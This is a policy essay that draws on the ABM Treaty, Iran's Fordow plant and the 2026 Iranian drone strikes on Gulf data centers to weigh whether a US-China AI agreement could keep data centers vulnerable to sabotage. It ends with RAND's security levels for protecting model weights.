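Bush gave formal notice on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. The treaty's exit clause required the departing party to describe the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardized its supreme interests. The other party did not need to have caused those events, and no court or commission had to agree. The American note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction to other states and non-state groups, and the development of long-range missiles to deliver them.

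The September 11 attacks made it much harder to argue that Americans should remain undefended for the sake of a treaty, even though a missile defense would not have stopped the hijacked airliners. Bush also said in his note that the United States had to defend its forces abroad and its allies as well as its own territory, but the treaty banned placing defenses against long-range missiles in other countries. An amendment that only allowed a small site in the United States might therefore not have satisfied him.

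Russia did not dispute that the exit was legal. Putin (2001), in *Pres. Putin's Response to US ABM Withdrawal*, called the decision mistaken but said it was no surprise. On 14 June 2002, the day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Congressional Research Service regards this as a symbolic gesture because START II had never entered into force. The declaration still had some practical value, since putting several warheads on one missile is a cheap way to overwhelm a defense.

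Russia stayed in START I, although the Soviet Union had announced in 1991 that it would treat a US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving. In May 2002 Russia agreed to another treaty to reduce long-range nuclear forces, knowing that the United States was about to expand its defenses. The Soviet threat had made so little impression that nobody mentioned it at the Senate's 1992 hearings on START I. A similar warning attached to an AI agreement might be equally weak if the country making it had other reasons to stay.

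### Whether the exit did harm

The argument that the withdrawal did little harm is that the American defense stayed small. The United States had five interceptors in Alaskan silos by the end of 2004 and 44 in Alaska and California by 2017. The ABM Treaty had allowed 100, but only around the capital or a missile field. The new system stayed under that number but would have broken the treaty's rules on where interceptors could be placed and what they could defend.

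New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. If each of the 44 interceptors stopped one warhead, they would stop less than 3 percent of a Russian attack with 1,550 warheads. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2010 that the United States might eventually be able to stop dozens of long-range missiles from a new adversary, but not hundreds from Russia.

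Russian planners had reason to consider a worse case, in which an American first strike left Russia with only 200 warheads and the same 44 interceptors could stop 22 percent of the retaliation. The planners also could not be sure that the number of interceptors would stay at 44. China, which had never been a party to the treaty, had even more reason to worry. In 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, fewer than the number of interceptors the United States eventually deployed.

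Critics of the withdrawal argue that it removed a restraint on offensive weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the treaty with helping to make later reductions in nuclear arsenals possible. However, both superpowers added warheads in the 1970s and 1980s while the treaty limited their defenses. The United States and Russia then agreed to lower limits in May 2002, after the United States had announced its withdrawal, and again in 2010.

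Better evidence for an arms race came in March 2018, when Putin presented several new weapons to Russia's parliament and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. Each was meant to get around missile defenses:

- The Sarmat, a heavy missile, could approach over the South Pole, away from defenses that face north.
- The Avangard, a glider released by a missile, could maneuver on its way to the target.
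- The Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, could take a long detour around interceptors.
- The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered drone, would travel underwater.

Putin had an interest in blaming Washington for Russia's new weapons, and Soviet engineers had begun work on a nuclear glider in the 1980s, when the treaty was still in force. But they were responding to Ronald Reagan's plan for a much larger missile defense, so the glider's history still supports the view that defenses prompt new weapons. The withdrawal probably made such weapons more attractive without being their only cause. If so, Russia's moderate reaction in 2002 was a poor guide to the withdrawal's long-term harm.

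Grego (2012), in *Little to Show for a Decade Without the ABM Treaty*, judged that the United States had also gained little from ten years of freedom to build missile defenses. Even an unreliable defense might be worth having against a single North Korean missile, the danger Bush had named. But critics have long doubted that the system's tests showed it could stop one.

### Golden Dome and the end of New START

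In December 2016 the U.S. Congress repealed the 1999 policy commitment to a "limited" missile defense. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a shield against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by countries as strong as the United States. The program, called Golden Dome, would include interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty had banned.

The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome program, plans a first stage by 2028 and a second by 2035. The first would mainly connect existing systems to protect against a small state's missiles or a surprise attack on American leaders. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises lawmakers on costs, estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system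 that would fully carry out Trump's order. Flight tests of the space interceptors are due to begin in 2027. Lamb and Grego reject the project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026), but Russia and China have to plan for the possibility that some of it will work.

New START, the last limit on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026) write in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep observing the main limits, but Washington said that it wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, Kommersant, 2026). As with the ABM Treaty, Washington was unwilling to continue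 a two-party limit because of concern about a country outside it.

China has little reason to accept one. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump said in November that when the United States asks China to stop building weapons, the Chinese ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their statement. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they did not set a timetable either.

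### Outsiders and an AI limit

Third parties could put an AI agreement under pressure much sooner than they did the ABM Treaty. The attack that the Rumsfeld Commission feared required an intercontinental missile, which takes years to develop. A disloyal employee or a terrorist with a drone could damage a data center today, and Iran's 2026 attacks on data centers in the Gulf showed that states outside a US-China agreement may strike such sites too. A president whose country had just lost a data center could justify withdrawal much more easily than Bush, who had to rely largely on forecasts.

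A third country might also try to build superintelligence. If it buried its data centers, the United States and China could have trouble stopping it, while their own sites stayed vulnerable to sabotage. Each might then want to leave the agreement even if it fully trusted the other. Few other countries could get enough advanced chips to compete soon, so this danger seems more distant than terrorism.

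The agreement could allow thin defenses, such as fences, guards and short-range weapons against drones, while banning bunkers and larger missile defenses. Some of the agreements that the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics signed in September 1997 offer a precedent. They tried to separate defenses against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty allowed, from those it restricted. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) reproduces the texts.

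A thin missile defense was tolerable because Russia could fire far more warheads than the United States could intercept. Sabotage of an AI project, however, is supposed to stay small so that it does not start a war. Interceptors that could stop ten missiles from a minor power could also stop ten from China, which would then need a larger and more dangerous attack to succeed. Guards who keep out terrorists would also keep out Chinese saboteurs. The United States and China might agree on a thin defense and later find that it had ruled out the mildest forms of sabotage. The defense could also grow, as American ambitions for missile defense did after 1999.

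Adding parties would help only with governments willing to join. In 1997 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a memorandum to join Russia as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty, but the memorandum never took effect. The United States sent its notice of withdrawal to all four governments in 2001, but the states it feared, such as North Korea, had never been parties, and terrorist groups cannot join at all. A country with a small AI industry might also demand large concessions before signing, as China does over nuclear weapons. If any member could end the agreement for all, as under the 1922 naval treaty, each new member would add another way for it to fail.

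A longer notice period would give a rival more time to respond. The ABM Treaty required only six months' notice, but construction gave further warning because the United States needed another two and a half years to install its first five interceptors. An AI agreement would need a notice period longer than the time it takes to protect a data center, or the departing state could be safe before its rival had decided what to do. Even a long notice period has limits, because a government could design a bunker and buy equipment for it while still complying. If other countries were attacking its data centers, it might break the agreement rather than wait two years to leave.

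Notice of withdrawal could also provoke the attack that the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary. Russia lost nothing by waiting in 2002, because it could still retaliate after the United States had built its interceptors. A state that relied on sabotage would know that it might lose its chance when the notice period ended. It could use the months before then to negotiate or to prepare a strike.

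## Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near the city of Qom. In 2015 Iran agreed not to enrich uranium there for 15 years, but it kept the tunnels and resumed enrichment less than four years after the limits took effect. The United States bombed the plant in June 2025. Restricting what a country can do inside a hardened site, as the 2015 agreement did, is an alternative to banning bunkers outright.

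Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, linked in groups called cascades, separate it by spinning uranium gas. The same centrifuges can produce uranium for most power reactors, which need it enriched to less than 5 percent, and for weapons, which use about 90 percent.

### A small plant in a deep tunnel

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, about Fordow in September 2009, when Western governments were about to expose it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran nuclear program* reports that Iran said it had built the plant because of threats against its larger one at Natanz. Inspectors arrived the next month and found construction well advanced. Work had begun between 2002 and 2004, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, so Iran had hidden the site from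 inspectors for at least five years.

Files seized from an Iranian archive in 2018 disprove Iran's claim that construction started only in 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that tracks nuclear programs. The files connect the tunnels to the Amad Plan, Iran's earlier effort to design nuclear weapons. Threats against Natanz may have been a reason to finish the plant, but they cannot fully explain why Iran began it.

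Estimates of Fordow's depth range from at least 80 meters to nearly 100. *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the plant's area at about 54,000 square feet, slightly less than an American football field. The grounds of the Stargate data center in Abilene are about 700 times as large. Fordow had room for some 3,000 centrifuges, which American officials thought could produce enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (Iran Watch, 2009) calculated that, at the rate Iran's centrifuges were then working, producing enough for one bomb would take two years.

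### The zone of immunity

Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister at the time, described the danger from Fordow as Iran approaching a "zone of immunity". In an account published by Tablet, he defined the zone as the point where an attack would cause too little damage and delay to be worthwhile. Iran could enter it without having a bomb, as long as its program was protected well enough that nobody could stop it from building one later.

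Katz's *Barak* reports that in February 2012, after Iran had decided to start up Fordow, Barak warned that it was close to that point. He was concerned about more than depth, and told CNN that Iran was entering the zone by spreading its work over "many more sites with many more hidden elements", according to The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*. In the terms used for AI projects, Iran was combining hardening with dispersal and concealment.

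The idea creates pressure to attack early, even when no weapon is near, because a later strike would achieve less. For example, a strike this year might delay a program by three years, and a strike next year by only three months. A government unsure of its rival's intentions would normally wait for better intelligence, but here it would lose most of its power to act while it waited. Barak acknowledged that Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a bomb. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the idea changed the usual trigger for an attack from a decision to build a weapon to the protection of the means to build one.

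Barak estimated in the CNN interview that only about nine months remained. The Jewish Press (2012) reported in November that the deadline, first expected around then, had moved to the following spring or early summer. Israel let that deadline pass too. +972 Magazine's *The attack on Iran that wasn’t* interprets Barak's memoir as an argument for preventive war, so the warnings were probably more than a bluff. They may also have been meant to push Washington to act.

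The deadline also depended on who would bomb the plant. Israel had no weapon that could destroy Fordow, but the United States had much heavier bombs and could wait longer. An attacker with weaker weapons has less time to act, and may want to strike while its stronger ally still sees no urgency. Relying on American help probably made it easier for Israel to hold back in 2012, but a state without such an ally would have had to decide alone.

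### What the 2015 deal required

Iran, six world powers and the European Union concluded the nuclear deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, in July 2015. It required Iran to keep all nuclear material out of Fordow for 15 years and to turn the plant into a "nuclear, physics and technology centre". Iran could keep 1,044 centrifuges there, in six cascades. Two cascades would spin without uranium in preparation for making stable isotopes, which are used in medicine and industry, and the other four would stand idle. Iran had to put the plant's other centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring.

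| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 3,000 | 1,044 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 700 | None |
| Inspections | Regular IAEA safeguards | Daily |
| Tunnels | In place | In place |

Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* gives the earlier centrifuge counts, and NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, lists the daily inspections. None of the main nuclear terms required Iran to fill in the tunnels or make them easier to attack. In 2016, while the deal was in force, Iran strengthened the site by stationing S-300 air-defense missiles there.

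The deal made Fordow's protection matter less to the other governments. A bunker with no uranium in it was not an urgent target, and inspectors who visited every day would notice if uranium returned. Iran kept a facility it had spent years building, which was probably easier to accept than demolishing it. But the arrangement depended on warning. If Iran expelled the inspectors, other governments would know that something was wrong, but the mountain above the plant would already protect it from attack.

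Iran also did little to convert the plant beyond the isotope work that the deal specifically required, according to Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2019) in *Conversion of Fordow*. They also considered the deal's description of the future center ambiguous. Idle centrifuges did not make it more awkward for Iran to resume enrichment, though a laboratory full of foreign scientists might have.

The deal's limit on enrichment at Fordow was supposed to last until 2031, but the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran announced in November 2019 that it would enrich uranium to 5 percent at Fordow, and it began enriching to 20 percent there in January 2021. By early 2023 it was enriching up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Most of the 18 months between the American exit and Iran's announcement seem to have been spent on political decisions, since the tunnels were ready and still held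 1,044 centrifuges.

The main weakness of limiting only the use of a hardened site is that it leaves a shorter breakout time, which is the time a state needs to go from compliance to a position its rival can no longer stop. Breakout time normally includes construction, but a state with a finished bunker has already done that work.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. It apparently damaged some buildings above ground at Fordow without reaching the centrifuges below. New Lines Magazine's *The Fordow Conundrum* described the Israeli strategy as destroying as much of the program as possible and leaving the final strike, on Fordow, to the United States. Barak, long out of office, said in Arab News' *Only full-scale war or new deal can stop Iran’s nuclear program* (2025) that Israel could not significantly delay the program by itself.

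American bombers attacked Fordow on 22 June with the heaviest conventional bombs in the US arsenal. On paper the plant was deeper than those bombs could reach, but it seems to have been wrecked anyway, so comparing the two depths is a poor way to predict whether a site will survive. Judgments of the result differed widely:

| Who made the judgment | Subject | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, after the strikes | Iran's main enrichment plants | "Completely and totally obliterated" |
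| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a preliminary report | The whole program | A delay of some months, with low confidence |
| Other US officials | The whole program | A delay of about two years |
| Nuclear analysts David Albright and Spencer Faragasso | Fordow | Probably destroyed and out of operation |
| IAEA head Rafael Grossi, in September 2025 | Fordow | Almost all sensitive equipment destroyed |

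Much of this disagreement was about Iran's nuclear program as a whole rather than the plant at Fordow. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and bombing a centrifuge hall does not destroy uranium stored elsewhere. Grossi said Iran could enrich the existing stock to weapons grade within a few weeks.

The attacks also made it harder to find out what remained. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

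### New tunnels

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the war had not formally ended by late November. There is little sign that Fordow has recovered. The US intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, testified in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that satellite images showed no restoration at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan.

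Iran has also been building at other sites, the best known of which is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex two kilometers south of Natanz. Iran announced the complex in 2020 as a place to assemble centrifuges, after suspected Israeli sabotage of an above-ground workshop. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* found more road activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year, along with stronger tunnel entrances. The analysts could not confirm an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside, and they doubted the site was ready to enrich uranium.

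Even the depth of Pickaxe Mountain is uncertain. Some analysts estimate 80 to 100 meters from the amount of excavated rock outside, but CSIS points out that a tunnel produces the same amount of rock whether it runs up, down or level. Satellites are therefore much less useful for enforcing a depth limit than for enforcing a ban on digging.

Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June 2026 in which Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". Construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued. *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), published by FDD, a think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, called this a violation. However, the quoted promise does not mention tunnels, and Iran could argue that the status quo included construction already under way. An agreement on AI data centers would need to state whether unfinished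 construction may continue.

Another buried site has appeared near Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Visible work began in December 2025, and by November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). One analyst thinks it may be a missile base, while others cannot rule out a nuclear purpose.

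### What burial gained and cost Iran

Burial protected Fordow from Israel but not from the United States. Pickaxe Mountain may be safer. American and Israeli forces did not strike it in either campaign, and TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* takes this as a sign that the site is a hard target. They may also have seen less reason to bomb a plant that was not yet working. The site's protection could be temporary, since the United States is developing a successor to its largest bunker-busting bomb. Trump said in November that any new strikes would "definitely" include the site.

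The evidence that burial provokes attack is more mixed. Fordow led Israeli leaders to talk about attacking in 2012, but they did not attack for another 13 years. They then also bombed sites above ground, so leaving everything exposed would not have kept Iran safe. The 2015 deal eased the pressure for a time even though the plant stayed underground, which suggests that what a buried site contains can matter more than the fact that it is buried.

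Attacks also encouraged Iran to build underground. It announced Pickaxe Mountain after the sabotage of 2020 and dug faster there after the bombing of 2025. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect limited sabotage to restrain a rival's AI project. A government that had just lost a data center to sabotage would have a stronger reason to bury the next one, so an agreement against hardening would be hardest to maintain just after one side had exploited the vulnerability that the agreement preserved.

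### Centrifuges and AI chips

A state could not put a frontier data center in a space like Fordow. Centrifuges use little electricity, so a plant the size of a football field could affect the nuclear balance without large cooling equipment outside. A gigawatt of AI chips would need far more room and cooling, so it would be harder to install in secret.

Iran's enriched uranium can remain a danger after the loss of Fordow, much as copied model weights would outlast a data center. Weights are easier to save, because a copy costs almost nothing and can be sent abroad over a network. But they need chips to run on, so destroying enough compute would disable even a finished AI model, whereas destroying centrifuges does not disable a finished bomb.

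Limits on use would be harder to check at an AI site, because a forbidden training run doesn't leave physical traces the way enrichment does. In 2023, inspectors at Fordow found particles enriched to 83.7 percent, well above the level Iran was openly producing. A data center converted to serving ordinary customers would also keep all its chips, and its operator could return to training by changing the software, whereas resuming enrichment at Fordow required bringing uranium back into the tunnel.

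The supply of AI chips might be easier to control than the supply of centrifuges. Fordow's original centrifuges followed a 1970s design that Iran had obtained from a Pakistani smuggling network, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, and Iran could make its own. Few factories can produce the best AI chips, which fall behind newer ones within a few years. A government with a buried data center would have to keep bringing in new chips to stay competitive, and inspectors could count them at the entrance.

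## The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Intercept (2026) called these the first deliberate attacks on private data centers in military history. None of the sites was buried or armored, whereas Iran was digging new tunnels for its nuclear program at the time. The sites ran banking, food-delivery and other everyday services, so the attacks are a limited guide to how an AI training campus in the United States or China would fare.

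### Two of three zones

Amazon first reported that "objects" had struck one of the UAE sites at about 4:30 p.m. local time, causing sparks and a fire. Firefighters cut off power to the building and its generators while they worked, according to Amazon's status page, quoted by 404 Media. Amazon did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, The Stack noted. It then described structural damage, power failures and, at some sites, water damage from the firefighting, according to CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. It was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the Bahrain site or at something nearby.

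Cloud companies expect buildings to fail occasionally, so they divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from one another. The drones disabled two of AWS's three zones in the UAE at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard recovery plans. If each zone independently had a 1 percent chance of failing in any month, two or more of the three would fail in the same month about once in 280 years. That estimate doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can make several zones fail on the same day.

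Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected recovery "to be prolonged". Service in the UAE was still disrupted on 11 March, and Iranian attacks damaged AWS facilities in Bahrain again in March and April. According to SMEX, a digital-rights group, Amazon thought restoring everything would probably take months.

Amazon urged its customers in the Middle East to "take action now to migrate those workloads to alternate AWS Regions", in a message quoted in Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*. Customers were responsible for their own backups outside the region. A bank with a recent copy in Europe could restart there, but one whose data was only in the UAE had to rely on the damaged region. Banks could move partly because they need few servers by Amazon's standards. An AI company could copy its model weights just as easily, but to continue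 a frontier training run it would need another site with hundreds of thousands of free chips.

### Iran's list of targets

Iranian state television said the attacks were meant to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. A drone strike seems unlikely to reveal that role. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, found no public evidence that any military was using the three sites. The US government generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on American bases.

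On 11 March an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The list included six IBM facilities, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, according to Vogt and Kollars in a Modern War Institute essay.

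*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. A strike on 11 March hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the Revolutionary Guards and the army, and disrupted their pay.

Under the law of armed conflict, a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Planned military use can count as a contribution, but the advantage cannot be speculative. According to Just Security, a data center does not become a lawful target merely because it once trained a model that an army now uses elsewhere. A preventive strike on an AI campus would be difficult to justify by this standard, because the attacker would be acting on a forecast of what the finished AI might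 do. Separately, the attacker would have to show that it had a legal right to use force at all.

### From the Gulf to a training campus

The strikes confirmed that commercial data centers have little protection against military weapons. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes them as guarded against intruders but not against drones and missiles. Emily Harding points out in the CSIS article that technology companies have strong security departments but no air defenses. The drone in Bahrain caused damage without hitting the building. A frontier AI campus is also a fixed commercial site, and it contains much more expensive equipment.

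Iran's drones had to travel only a few hundred kilometers across the Persian Gulf, whereas the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is about 11,000 kilometers from Beijing. Distance alone would not make the site safe. The Marathon Initiative (2023), a research group that studies competition between great powers, warned that China might attack American territory with conventional weapons. It quoted the statement in the US government's 2018 defense strategy that the homeland was "no longer a sanctuary". American bombers flew from Missouri to attack Fordow in 2025, although China's defenses would be far harder to get through than Iran's. China and the United States could probably each hit at least a few of the other's data centers without using nuclear weapons.

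The likely retaliation is a greater obstacle. Iran was already under heavy bombardment when it attacked the Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain, so it had less to lose by widening the war. Neither of those countries has nuclear weapons. A Chinese missile attack on a data center in Texas could start a war between two nuclear powers.

Vogt and Kollars think Iran wanted to punish economically important American companies and the local organizations that relied on them, and to threaten more attacks if its demands were not met. Strikes can do both without permanently destroying any data center. By contrast, a government trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to disable the computing that the project needed, and keep it disabled. The Gulf strikes are therefore better evidence that data centers are easy to damage than that damaging them would end an AI project.

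Data centers that American and Chinese companies use abroad may be a closer match. Vogt and Kollars mention Johor, in Malaysia, where companies from both countries are investing heavily, and new sites in southern Taiwan. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but think that in a wider war it might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to data centers there.

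### Calls for more protection

Many experts who wrote about the strikes wanted governments to protect data centers better. Under Harding's proposal, the United States would announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. It would not name the companies, and it would respond to the first test of this policy with "decisive force". Harding also wants the government to share intelligence with the companies sooner and to consider acting as a backup insurer if ordinary policies do not cover acts of war.

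Harding's main proposal is deterrence by punishment, which a government could adopt without burying or arming its data centers. If the policy covered Chinese sabotage of an American AI project, it would conflict with MAIM, which depends on each side being able to sabotage the other's projects without starting a war. An agreement to keep data centers vulnerable would need to exempt some kinds of sabotage from the policy, which would be hard for any American president to explain to the public.

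Vogt and Kollars also favor defending the largest campuses. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research institute RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for making the whole American AI ecosystem more resilient. They are concerned with the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they draw on the Cold War, but they give nearly the opposite advice. Michael Mazarr, another RAND analyst, would have the United States hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure.

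Developers seem to have changed their plans less than these writers would like. Cheap energy still attracts investors to the Gulf, and the Saudi and Omani governments are committing to data centers of several gigawatts. In the United States, companies are planning 67 percent of new facilities in rural areas. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI sites far from cities, but the companies are choosing these areas to save on energy. Eight months after the Gulf strikes, the largest American projects, such as SpaceX's planned campus in Arizona, were still becoming more concentrated.

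### The CNAS study

American experts have also discussed attacking data centers in China. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The study is about how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerges, a much broader subject than the call to consider bombing that some headlines described. It recommends an exercise in which officials would work through when and how they might stop China from developing AGI.

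Stokes considers both sabotage and military force. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on how a country that had fallen behind might try to sabotage the leading country's AGI, by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins also quotes the observation that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions", though Stokes acknowledges that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have not crossed.

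Stokes accepts that the United States is some months ahead but worries that China could catch up through a surprise breakthrough. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to preventive strikes before China has AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the nonprofit Project on Government Oversight, replied that attacking data centers over how China might later use them would be extremely reckless. An article on the Chinese-language site Chinesepress conceded that a think tank does not make American policy, but argued that even discussing such strikes in public would poison the atmosphere.

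MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries, but the options in Stokes's study are all ways for the United States to stop China. A Chinese official who read about the study would have a new reason to protect China's data centers, and might suspect that an American offer to ban bunkers was meant to keep targets exposed. The offer might be more persuasive if it began with American sites or gave Chinese inspectors access to them.

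### Hundreds of targets or a few dozen

The feasibility of any such attack would depend on how many data centers had to be disabled. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither country could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hundreds is a reasonable estimate of the number of targets if the aim is to disable nearly all of a country's AI compute. A Chinese government-affiliated institute counted more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024, according to the intelligence company Strider (2025). The count does not show how many were working or how many were large.

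An attacker trying to stop a single frontier training run would probably have far fewer targets, because most data centers are too small to host one. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide can draw 19.6 gigawatts in total, which limits how many can be very large.

| Power that a training run needs at one site | Largest possible number of the 96 sites that could supply it |
|---|---|
| 250 megawatts | 78 |
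| 500 megawatts | 39 |
| 1,000 megawatts | 19 |

The real numbers must be lower, because these are calculated as if every site above the threshold only just reaches it and the rest use no power. They also count sites in every country. Epoch AI's database is incomplete, but the sites it misses are more likely to be small. If a run needed 500 megawatts in one place, a rival would therefore have to disable a few dozen sites at most, rather than hundreds, to prevent it from restarting elsewhere. That would still be a major attack on a nuclear power.

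Mazarr's objection is stronger once training has finished, because copies of the weights could run at many smaller data centers and a rival might face hundreds of targets. It would also be stronger if companies learned to split one training run among many sites. Either possibility would put an attacker under the kind of time pressure that Barak described for Fordow.

China would need about 14 data centers like Huawei's at Horinger to match the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. If Horinger is typical of China's larger data centers, the United States would have to hit many more sites than China would to destroy the same amount of compute. A rule against dispersal would then mostly require American companies to keep doing what they already do, while China might have to gather its chips into larger, more exposed sites.

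## Protecting models from theft while leaving sites open to attack

Bombing dozens of data centers would be a major act of war, so a government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would probably try hacking it or recruiting its employees first. Thieves use the same methods to copy model weights. An agreement to keep AI projects vulnerable would therefore have to specify how much a company may protect its computers as well as its buildings.

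### Five levels of security

The usual scale for protection against model theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. For the report, RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and asked experts how feasible each was for different attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
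|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in most of their standard operations | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

The top two levels differ mainly in how much effort the attacker puts in. A leading state can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. At level 5, a company keeps weights on a completely isolated network unless customers are using them, and nobody enters the site unsupervised. Security comes before keeping the system running, so engineers cannot plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault.

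In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about the highest levels, so the levels serve more as goals than as guarantees. Some thought the measures in level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) places the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, with a few measures from level 4. Anthropic, for example, lets its computers run only approved programs and limits how fast data can leave its network. But in April 2026, unauthorized users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach its Mythos Preview model on the day the company began a limited release.

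In February, Anthropic (2026) said that the strongest protections might be impossible without collective action. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends about level 4 for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors do not.

### RAND's design for a level 5 site

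RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a level 5 site that developers could build with today's technology. Inference means running a finished model rather than training one. The design gains security partly by giving up flexibility. Its software is fixed, its outside connections are limited, and few people may enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and trial projects.

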